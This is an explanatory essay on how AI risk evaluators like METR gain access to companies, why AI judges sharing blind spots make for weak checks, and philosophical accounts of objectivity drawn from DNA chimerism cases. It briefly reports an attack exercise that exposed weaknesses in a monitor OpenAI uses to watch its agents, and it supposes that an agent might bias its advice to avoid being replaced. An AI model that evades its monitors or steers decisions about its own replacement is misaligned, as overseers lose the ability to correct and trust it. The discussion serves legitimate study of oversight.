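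METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the removed evidence well. This matters because METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What access costs

METR's access to Anthropic has grown over the past year, and so has the amount it can't publish. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contains no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. By November METR had seen far more, and most of its best evidence was secret.

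Some critics think METR was never independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't one. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research, and Gyges traces some of its funding indirectly to investors in Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges expects that METR's staff could "simply be kicked out" if they were difficult, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

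These are reasons to expect bias, not evidence that METR's findings were biased. In its October review, METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is evidence that it wasn't only trying to please the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both autumn reviews, so the reviews don't show what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high.

An evaluator who depends on companies for access can still expose more problems than an independent one. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 company risk reports hide a serious problem, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. Olga works from public documents, finds 60 of the 200 problems, and publishes them all. Irene works inside the companies and finds 160, but she keeps quiet about half of them because she is afraid of losing her access. She still exposes 80 problems, which is 20 more than Olga.

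Irene's clean reports are less useful. She issues 920 of them, and 120 of those cases have a hidden problem, or about 13%. For Olga the figure is 140 out of 940, or about 15%, so a clean report from Irene is hardly more reassuring than one from Olga. Irene's dependence does the most harm when readers don't know about it, because a reader who believes she publishes everything she finds will expect only 40 hidden problems in 840 clean reports, or about 5%.

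Evaluators can reduce this harm by disclosing their conditions, as METR and Apollo Research have the right to do. But they can disclose only what they know about, and an evaluator who softens a sentence because she likes the people she works beside may not notice doing it.

### Audits that a company can't cancel

A law can take away the company's power to end the arrangement, and Illinois passed one in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028.

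Compulsory audits can still be biased if the companies choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

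The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. It does suggest that auditors can become more independent without cutting every tie to the industry. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

But the auditors in Gujarat had a large advantage because they knew how to measure smoke, and others could repeat their measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the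 model to do well on those tests. An auditor then has to rely on her own judgement, and if she can't publish her evidence, others can't learn from it or correct it.

EconoTimes reports similar doubts from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face. Evaluators use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Testing a model alone can also mislead, because the software around it may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

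Some of an evaluator's findings are easier to check. In October a METR employee and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research reported that three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour had revealed several new weaknesses. OpenAI's engineers can test whether an attack works, whatever they think of the attackers' funding or personal ties, but they can't test a claim that the overall risk is low in the same way.

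### AI systems as judges

Human evaluators are also scarce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do work is falling fast, while the cost of having people check it can't fall nearly as much. Companies will therefore be tempted to have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues expect this to create false confidence, because the two AIs may share blind spots. They present this as an argument, but others have measured parts of the problem.

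An AI judge may favour one side even though it has no salary or shares. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

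A model may prefer its own work because that work is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions that have definite answers, in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They found that much of the preference was justified, since stronger models more often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model got an answer wrong, it was particularly likely to prefer that answer to a correct one. This bias was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning before judging.

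A model that judges its own answers is least reliable in the cases where a developer needs a judge. If it makes a mistake because it misinterprets the problem, it will probably misinterpret the problem again when it marks the answer.

An AI judge from a different company is less independent than it may seem. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. The same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and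 more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. It would be fairer to compare the models' agreement with how often two people choose the same wrong answer. The models in both studies are also older than those in use now. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the verdicts of three AI judges as three independent opinions.

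The person who writes the instructions also influences the verdict. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. A judge who asks a model to interpret a constitution therefore faces much the same theoretical questions as one who interprets it herself. She has to choose how to present the case, and a different choice might produce a different ruling.

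### Three reviewers with one blind spot

A calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults in its software and three AI reviewers look for them. Each reviewer misses 20%, or 200 faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

so only 8 faults get past them all.

Now suppose that all three reviewers miss the same 150 faults, perhaps because they learned from the same text. Each still misses 200 in total, with the other 50 spread independently over the remaining 850 faults. The chance that all three miss any given one of those 850 is (50 ÷ 850)³, or about 0.0002, which adds less than one fault on average to the 150. Together the reviewers miss about 15% of the faults, almost twenty times as many as before.

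| Reviewers | Faults that everybody misses |
|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 200 |
| Three, with independent errors | 8 |
| Three, with the shared blind spot | about 150 |
| Ten, with the shared blind spot | 150 |
| Three with the shared blind spot, plus a person who misses 40% | about 60 |

Adding seven more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. The person in the last row is a much worse reviewer than any of the AI systems, but she finds 90 of the 150 faults they all miss because her errors are independent of theirs. She may lose this advantage if she reads their reports first and becomes convinced that nothing is wrong.

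A company can't tell which row it is in from the reviewers' agreement, because reviewers with a shared blind spot will agree that the 150 faults aren't there. It can plant known faults and count how many get past all the reviewers. If three reviewers who each miss 20% together miss 15%, their errors aren't independent. But this test finds only the blind spots that the person planting the faults thought to check, and if she asks an AI to invent the faults, it may leave out the same ones.

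### A view from everywhere?

What models have in common might be useful if it includes a wide knowledge of what people think is fair. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes that language models could offer a "view from everywhere". Rawls asked people to judge from behind a veil of ignorance, and his critics doubted that anybody could forget who they were. Neuman's argument is that a language model has no identity to forget:

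1. A person judges from one social position, which gives her interests to protect and limits what she knows about other people's lives.
2. A model has no class, sex, nationality or biography of its own, but its training text contains descriptions of a vast range of lives and moral traditions.
3. It might therefore reach impartial judgements by taking many identities into account, where Rawls's choosers have to ignore theirs.

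Neuman acknowledges that the text models learn from isn't a fair sample of humanity, because wealthy, educated and English-speaking people write more of it. Further training may also reward answers that sound fair. A model that recommends helping the poor could be applying Rawls's principle, maximising average welfare or repeating a phrase that raters liked, and its answer might look the same in each case. He also accepts that a common opinion isn't necessarily just.

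Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that models do have a standpoint, which builds up in layers, from the choice of training text to the conversation with a user. Each layer can have unintended effects. For example, the people who compiled C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. The remaining text still covers many people's lives, but the compilers' decisions helped determine whose lives a model trained on it would learn about.

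Murray-Rust and colleagues also reject the idea that combining many positions produces a neutral one. They draw on feminist philosophy, particularly Donna Haraway's, which holds that people become more objective when they state the position they are observing from and take responsibility for it. A model can't take responsibility for anything, and Murray-Rust and colleagues think that people already trust its statements more than they should.

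Their description fits the existing evidence better. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much more alike in their values than people within a single country. Neuman had discussed a similar pattern earlier in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which cites studies that found a consistent liberal orientation in most commercial models. A view from everywhere ought to reflect more of the disagreement between people.

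But Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which question framing accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire, which seems to leave little for a model's own "position" to explain. They can reply that the conversation is one of the layers. However, if every answer comes from some layer, no answer could count against their view unless they also predict which layer matters in a given case.

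### What would decide between them

In the paper's abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people, base models (which have had only pre-training) and finished models. The paper describes how to run the tests but contains no experimental results.

A researcher would invent a society of three groups, which Neuman calls the Orins, Belans and Taves. Say the Orins are 60% of the population, the Belans 30% and the Taves 10%. One policy gives the groups 8, 6 and 1 points of welfare, and another gives them 6, 6 and 4. The first has the higher average, 6.7 against 5.8, while the second is better for the worst-off group. The researcher asks the model to choose, then changes one thing at a time:

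- She tells the model that it is an Orin, or a Tave, or that it doesn't know which group it will belong to. An impartial judge shouldn't choose differently as an Orin than as a Tave.
- She gives the groups the names of real ones and keeps the numbers. If the choice changes, the model is responding to the names.
- She makes a historically powerful group the worst-off. A model that follows a principle will treat this group as it treated the Taves, while one that repeats familiar sympathies may not.
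- She compares the base model with the finished one. If the choice appears only after further training, it probably comes from the developer's examples and raters.

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy asked seven models to apply the theories of Rawls and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick to a society of thinking geometric shapes. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. This tests whether a model can apply a named theory, which it would need to do before anyone could consider its own choices principled. It doesn't show which theory the model would choose.

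If models failed Neuman's tests, that would seriously weaken his proposal, but passing wouldn't show that they judge from everywhere. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise average welfare in every case. It will choose the first policy whatever the groups are called and whichever group it is told it belongs to, so it will look impartial. But it will be applying Harsanyi's view rather than Rawls's because the developer chose that view.

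A better test of the two views would change the layers. Researchers could train several copies of a model using text and raters from different countries, then give them all the same choices. If the copies reached the same judgements, Neuman could say that the text had common content that didn't depend on who selected it. If their judgements varied with the text or the raters, Murray-Rust and colleagues would be right, and the results would show which layer was responsible. Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of added text can greatly change how often a model chooses a misaligned action, though they didn't test its views on justice.

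Developers could try to correct a model's position by adding neglected traditions to its training text. Neuman points out that they would then have to decide how much weight each tradition gets and whether hateful views should count, which he calls "an act of political philosophy".

He also suspects that today's chatbots seem impartial partly because they have nothing to lose. They don't own property or hold office. That may change as companies give AI agents lasting memories and long-term goals. For example, an agent that manages a company's budget may find its goal easier to reach if it isn't replaced. If the company asks it whether to switch to a cheaper agent, its advice could be biased even if it has no feelings about the matter.

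For these reasons Neuman wants models to advise people, not decide for them. If a council were planning to demolish a housing estate, a model could list objections that nobody in the room had thought of. But asking a model what the tenants would say wouldn't fulfil the council's duty to consult them, because the tenants have a right to be heard.

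## If nobody stands outside, what makes one judgement more objective?

The council may also decide better if it consults the tenants, because they know which flats are damp and which neighbours look after each other's children. But they have a stake in the decision, as do the builders and the architect who says the estate is beyond repair. Even if everybody is inside the situation, some views of the building may be more objective than others.

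### From "inside" to "equal"

The argument for that conclusion is short:

1. Every observer depends on something, such as a body, a language, instruments or interests.
2. So no observer is wholly outside.
3. So no observer's position is better than another's.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we add a premise, either that only a position wholly outside could be better than another or that all positions inside are equally limited. Neither is plausible. Some ladders reach the roof even though none reaches the Moon. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives a similar reply in defence of standpoint theory, the view that people's social positions affect what they can easily find out. She denies that all positions limit knowledge equally, and points out that someone can reject a universal standpoint without believing that all positions are equally limited.

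Suppose a customer suspects that a grocer's scales read too high. She puts a 1 kg bag of sugar on them, and they show 1,050 g. She isn't outside the dispute, because she wants her money back, and her test relies on the scales at the sugar factory. But the fault in the grocer's scales had no effect on the factory's. If the factory's scales are accurate to within 10 g, the bag weighs at most 1,010 g, so the grocer's scales read at least 40 g too high, whatever she hopes to find.

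Her test has relative independence, because the error she is looking for can't have affected the bag. The test would lose that independence if the same engineer had adjusted both sets of scales with the same faulty weight. The grocer's scales would then have shown 1,000 g, and she would have learned nothing.

In *Objectivity as Independence*, Reutlinger (2021) explains why this kind of independence comes in degrees. Calling a result independent only makes sense if we say what it is independent of and which alternatives we have in mind, for instance two different people doing the weighing. If the result would also be the same for a third person, it is independent of more. So one result can be more objective than another even if no result is independent of everything.

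Relativism faces another difficulty besides the objection that it refutes itself. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Someone who says that the grocer and the customer are equally right is claiming to have compared their positions, and she needs evidence for that claim as much as they need it for theirs.

### Two mothers who failed a DNA test

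People can correct a firmly held error without leaving the system of beliefs that produced it. *Situating Objectivity* (Erciyes, 2015) retells the case of Karen Keegan, who needed a kidney transplant in 1995. Doctors tested her family to find a donor, and the results implied that she was not the mother of her two sons. She insisted on a repeat test, which gave the same result. The doctors wondered whether the hospital had switched the babies, but the boys' DNA matched their father's. Some suspected that she had carried another woman's child and lied about it.

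Then the doctors tested Keegan's other tissues, including her thyroid, bladder and skin, and found two sets of DNA. Two embryos had fused in her mother's womb and grown into one person, which is known as chimerism. Keegan's blood came from one embryo, and her sons inherited their DNA from cells from the other.

Lydia Fairchild, a single mother in the United States, had a harder time. When she applied for welfare, officials tested her family and told her she was not her children's mother. A social worker said that DNA was "100 percent foolproof". Officials suspected her of fraud and told her she could lose the children permanently. When she had another baby, a court officer watched the birth and took samples immediately. The baby's DNA didn't match hers either, and officials now suspected she was a paid surrogate. Keegan's case eventually provided the explanation, and further tests showed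 that Fairchild was a chimera too.

Keegan's doctors still believed that children inherit DNA from their mothers and that laboratories can read it. They gave up only the assumption that a sample from one part of the body shows all of a person's DNA.

### What stays the same when the observer changes

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a fact is objective if it is invariant, meaning that it stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as changes in an observer's position or motion.

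His main examples come from physics. Suppose a lamp on a fast spaceship flashes twice. For observers on Earth, the flashes are 5 seconds apart in time and 3 light-seconds apart in space. (A light-second is the distance that light travels in a second.) For the crew, who are moving with the lamp, the flashes are 4 seconds apart and happen in the same place. The two groups disagree about both the time and the distance. But if they square the time, subtract the square of the distance and take the square root, they get the same answer:

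√(5² − 3²) = √(4² − 0²) = 4

Nozick counts this combined interval as more objective than the time or the distance alone. Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that a quantity can be relative without being subjective. The 5 seconds depend on the observer's motion but not on anyone's beliefs or wishes, and anyone moving the same way would measure them.

Reutlinger thinks Nozick's test is also too easy to pass. A person's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make the convictions objective. So he restricts the test to scientific evidence, and to changes in who collected it or what methods they used. On his version, evidence is objective relative to a given set of scientists and methods if any of those scientists, using any of those methods, would have obtained it, and nobody knows of a reason to distrust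 the comparison. For example, a second laboratory's agreement doesn't count if its method is known to be unreliable.

Researchers can check how much a result depends on who analysed the data by having other people analyse it too. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same football data to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. A reader who saw only one analysis wouldn't know how much its result depended on that team's choices.

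Keegan's result passed one such check because it stayed the same when the laboratory repeated the test, but it failed another when the doctors tested a different tissue. To see why the doctors needed both checks, suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory wrongly rules out a mother once in 1,000 tests, and that one mother in 100,000 is a chimera whose blood always gives the wrong result.

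| Cause of the wrong result | Chance of one wrong result | Chance of two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mistake | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chimerism | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

After one test, a laboratory mistake is a hundred times as likely as chimerism, but after two, chimerism is ten times as likely as two separate mistakes. The doctors were right that the laboratory hadn't made a mistake, but they could have tested her blood for years without finding the cause.

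Observers who can't stand outside a system need robustness, which is agreement between methods that fail in different ways. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) gives the example of a birdwatcher, who can be more confident about a species if both its colouring and its song fit, because bad light might mislead her about the colouring but not about the song. Douglas warns that agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are less independent, and that several unrelated causes may produce it by accident. One way to check a result's robustness is to list what could make each method go wrong and look for anything that appears on more than one list.

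In Fairchild's case, a witness to the birth and a DNA test could hardly have been wrong for the same reason. When the two disagreed, the officials kept trusting the test and explained the birth away. They could have compared the children with Fairchild's own mother, who would be their grandmother whichever embryo the egg came from.

Douglas also counts a result as more objective when people can reliably use it to do something else. The explanation of Keegan's case met this standard when it led to the right tests for Fairchild.

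### Where a claim comes from

Haraway cares less about whether results agree than about whether people can tell where they came from. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". One of her examples is a National Geographic anniversary book that presented colour pictures of the outer planets as if readers were seeing the planets for themselves. Technicians had assembled the pictures from digital signals and enhanced the colours.

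She doesn't object to such pictures. While walking her dogs, she wondered how the world appears to an animal that sees few colours but smells a great deal, and concluded that eyes and cameras select and organise what they show. She uses "situated knowledge" to mean knowledge from a particular position that other people can identify and question, which makes it more objective in her sense. A reader can check a picture of Jupiter by asking which wavelengths the camera recorded and who chose the colours.

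Nagel could accept much of this, because his observer never claims to have left his place in the world. Haraway's criticism applies to people who make that claim.

It also fits the DNA tests. "The DNA in this woman's blood doesn't match her children's" was true and identified the sample, while "She is not their mother" left the sample out and was false. But people can describe their position perfectly and still be wrong. Haraway agrees that "not just any partial perspective will do", and favours those that could help to build a world with less domination. However, a perspective could serve that political aim and still get the facts wrong.

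Harding argues that when different researchers repeat an experiment, any values on which they differ tend to show up as differences in their results. Values they all share don't, much as four astronomers who all react late can't discover this by comparing their times. She therefore calls ordinary objectivity too weak. Her "strong objectivity" requires scientists to study themselves and their community as critically as they study everything else.

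She recommends starting from the lives of people whom a society disadvantages. Her main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Some men could spend their days on abstract ideas because women cooked, cleaned and looked after the children. The better the women did this work, the less the men noticed it as work, and some treated it as part of women's nature. Someone who starts from the women's lives will ask why this work falls to women and how it affects the economy.

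Anybody can use these lives as a source of questions, though the answers still have to be found through research. Harding points out that Hegel argued that slavery is better understood from the activities of slaves than from those of their masters, though he wasn't a slave himself. To apply her method, researchers can list the assumptions everyone in their field shares, ask who benefits from them, and look for people whose lives don't fit them.

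Fairchild was such a person. She knew she had given birth to her children, so she had good reason to ask how a mother could fail the test. She could not answer the question herself, and the answer came from a laboratory. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding looks for critical distance in a standpoint outside a particular discipline. Fairchild was outside genetics in this sense, although she had more at stake than anyone else.

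### Criticism that changes minds

A good question achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. The American philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Failing a DNA test is evidence that a woman isn't the mother only if her blood contains all her DNA. Because scientists often don't notice such assumptions, Longino relies on critics to expose them. She sets four conditions for a community's criticism to count:

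- **Forums:** there are recognised places where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- **Uptake:** the community's beliefs change over time in response. Merely tolerating critics isn't enough.
- **Public standards:** critics and defenders can appeal to shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- **Equality of intellectual authority:** no relevant view loses because its supporters lack power.

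In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino calls the last condition "tempered equality". She doesn't mean that everybody should have equal authority on every subject. The better a community meets the four conditions, the more objective it is. An outsider can check part of this from records, for example by looking for objections that led a journal to correct a paper or a laboratory to change its procedure.

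Fairchild had a forum in court, but the lawyers she approached didn't want to contest DNA evidence. Her objections got little uptake, since officials kept their view even after a witnessed birth. They also gave her word little weight. *Objectivity Rehabilitated* (Axtell, 2016) describes Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice makes him give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. The officials may have trusted the test too much, but a welfare applicant they suspected of fraud was badly placed to make them reconsider.

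Critics who share standards with their opponents can win an argument without converting them to a new outlook. Longino cites the biologists Ruth Bleier, Anne Fausto-Sterling and others, who argued that studies attributing differences between the sexes to biological causes were badly designed or misused statistics. Like their critics, the researchers behind these studies believed that a theory should agree with the data, so they couldn't dismiss the objections as merely political.

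Critics may question a standard too, but only by relying on others that they leave alone for the moment. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, without ever putting it into dry dock. They can replace a rotten plank while standing on the others, and later stand on the new plank to replace one of those. Keegan's doctors likewise relied on DNA testing to correct a belief about DNA tests.

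Neurath compared us to sailors who must repair their ship at sea, which explains how we can correct our beliefs without standing outside them. The comparison doesn't show which beliefs need correcting. We find out when observations conflict with what we expect, as doctors did when a woman who remembered giving birth failed a maternity test. Such conflicts can arise even when everyone agrees that the beliefs are sound.

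Neurath's sailors are all on one ship, whereas scientists often work with models that don't fit together. Michela Massimi discusses such models in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), where she holds that scientists always work from the perspective of a particular time and culture but can still discover what the world is like. One of her examples is the atomic nucleus. Mid-twentieth-century physicists treated it as a drop of liquid to explain how it splits, and as a set of shells to explain why some nuclei are unusually stable.

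In earlier work Massimi proposed that a claim should meet the standards of its own perspective even when people with a different perspective assess it. A claim is less objective if only its supporters judge that it meets those standards, and researchers can check this by asking their rivals to assess it. The DNA results met a geneticist's standards for reading a sample. A midwife who had seen the birth would have been equally right, by her own standards, to say that Fairchild was the mother. Both could accept chimerism, which explains what each observed.

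Critics ask what a nucleus is really like if physicists need two incompatible models of it. Massimi can reply that each model supports different predictions, and that physicists can test these predictions regardless of which model they prefer. That is a good reason to trust the predictions, but it leaves open whether a single better model could replace both.

### Wrong from below, wrong together

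People at the bottom of a society can be as wrong as anyone else. They may lack information that the powerful keep to themselves, or have learned to accept the prevailing view. Haraway grants that their standpoints aren't "innocent", and warns against romanticising them. She still prefers these standpoints because people who have been ignored are more likely to notice when someone claims to see everything.

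Harding says that starting research from the lives of marginalized people is necessary for the greatest objectivity but doesn't guarantee it. "Necessary" is too strong for some subjects, since Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars without it. Her argument is much stronger for questions about work, families or medicine, where researchers' lives affect which problems they notice.

There is some evidence for Harding's claim about where problems come from. Rembrand Koning and colleagues studied more than 400,000 American biomedical patents and reported in 2021 that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce inventions concerned with women's health. The study doesn't show that women's inventions worked better, but Harding doesn't claim they do.

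Communities can also agree on something false. Longino concedes that an assumption shared by every member will escape criticism, and may even grow stronger by surviving discussion. AI reviewers with a shared blind spot present the same problem. Longino therefore wants communities to listen to outside critics, but admits that the right critics may live too far away or not yet have been born, so what a community accepts is only provisionally justified.

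Discussion can make matters worse. In an experiment published by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in 2011, 144 students gave numerical answers to the same factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate. A committee can reduce this effect by having its members write down their judgements before they talk.

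A community that invites outsiders has to decide which ones to listen to. A geography department can't reply to everyone who thinks the Earth is flat. Longino says a community has to respond only to criticism that, by its public standards, bears on its goals. But the officials who dealt with Fairchild could have given the same reason for dismissing her, because by their standards a mother's word didn't bear on a DNA result. A community that uses its standards to turn critics away should at least occasionally check those standards against cases where it can learn the answer independently. For example, a laboratory could run maternity tests on women who had children through IVF with their own eggs and count how many fail.

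Declaring one's position can become a ritual in which a researcher states her nationality, class and sex, then carries on exactly as before. Haraway anticipated this by asking for more than an admission of partiality. An empty declaration may be worse than none. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised made larger errors. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough.

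Declaring an interest is more useful if it leads someone to check the work. Suppose a nutritionist states that a soft-drink company paid for her study of sugar. Readers can't tell how much, if at all, the funding affected her result. If she also publishes her data and method, a researcher without such funding can repeat the analysis. If he gets the same answer, the funding probably didn't bias her analysis, although the company may still have influenced which data she collected.
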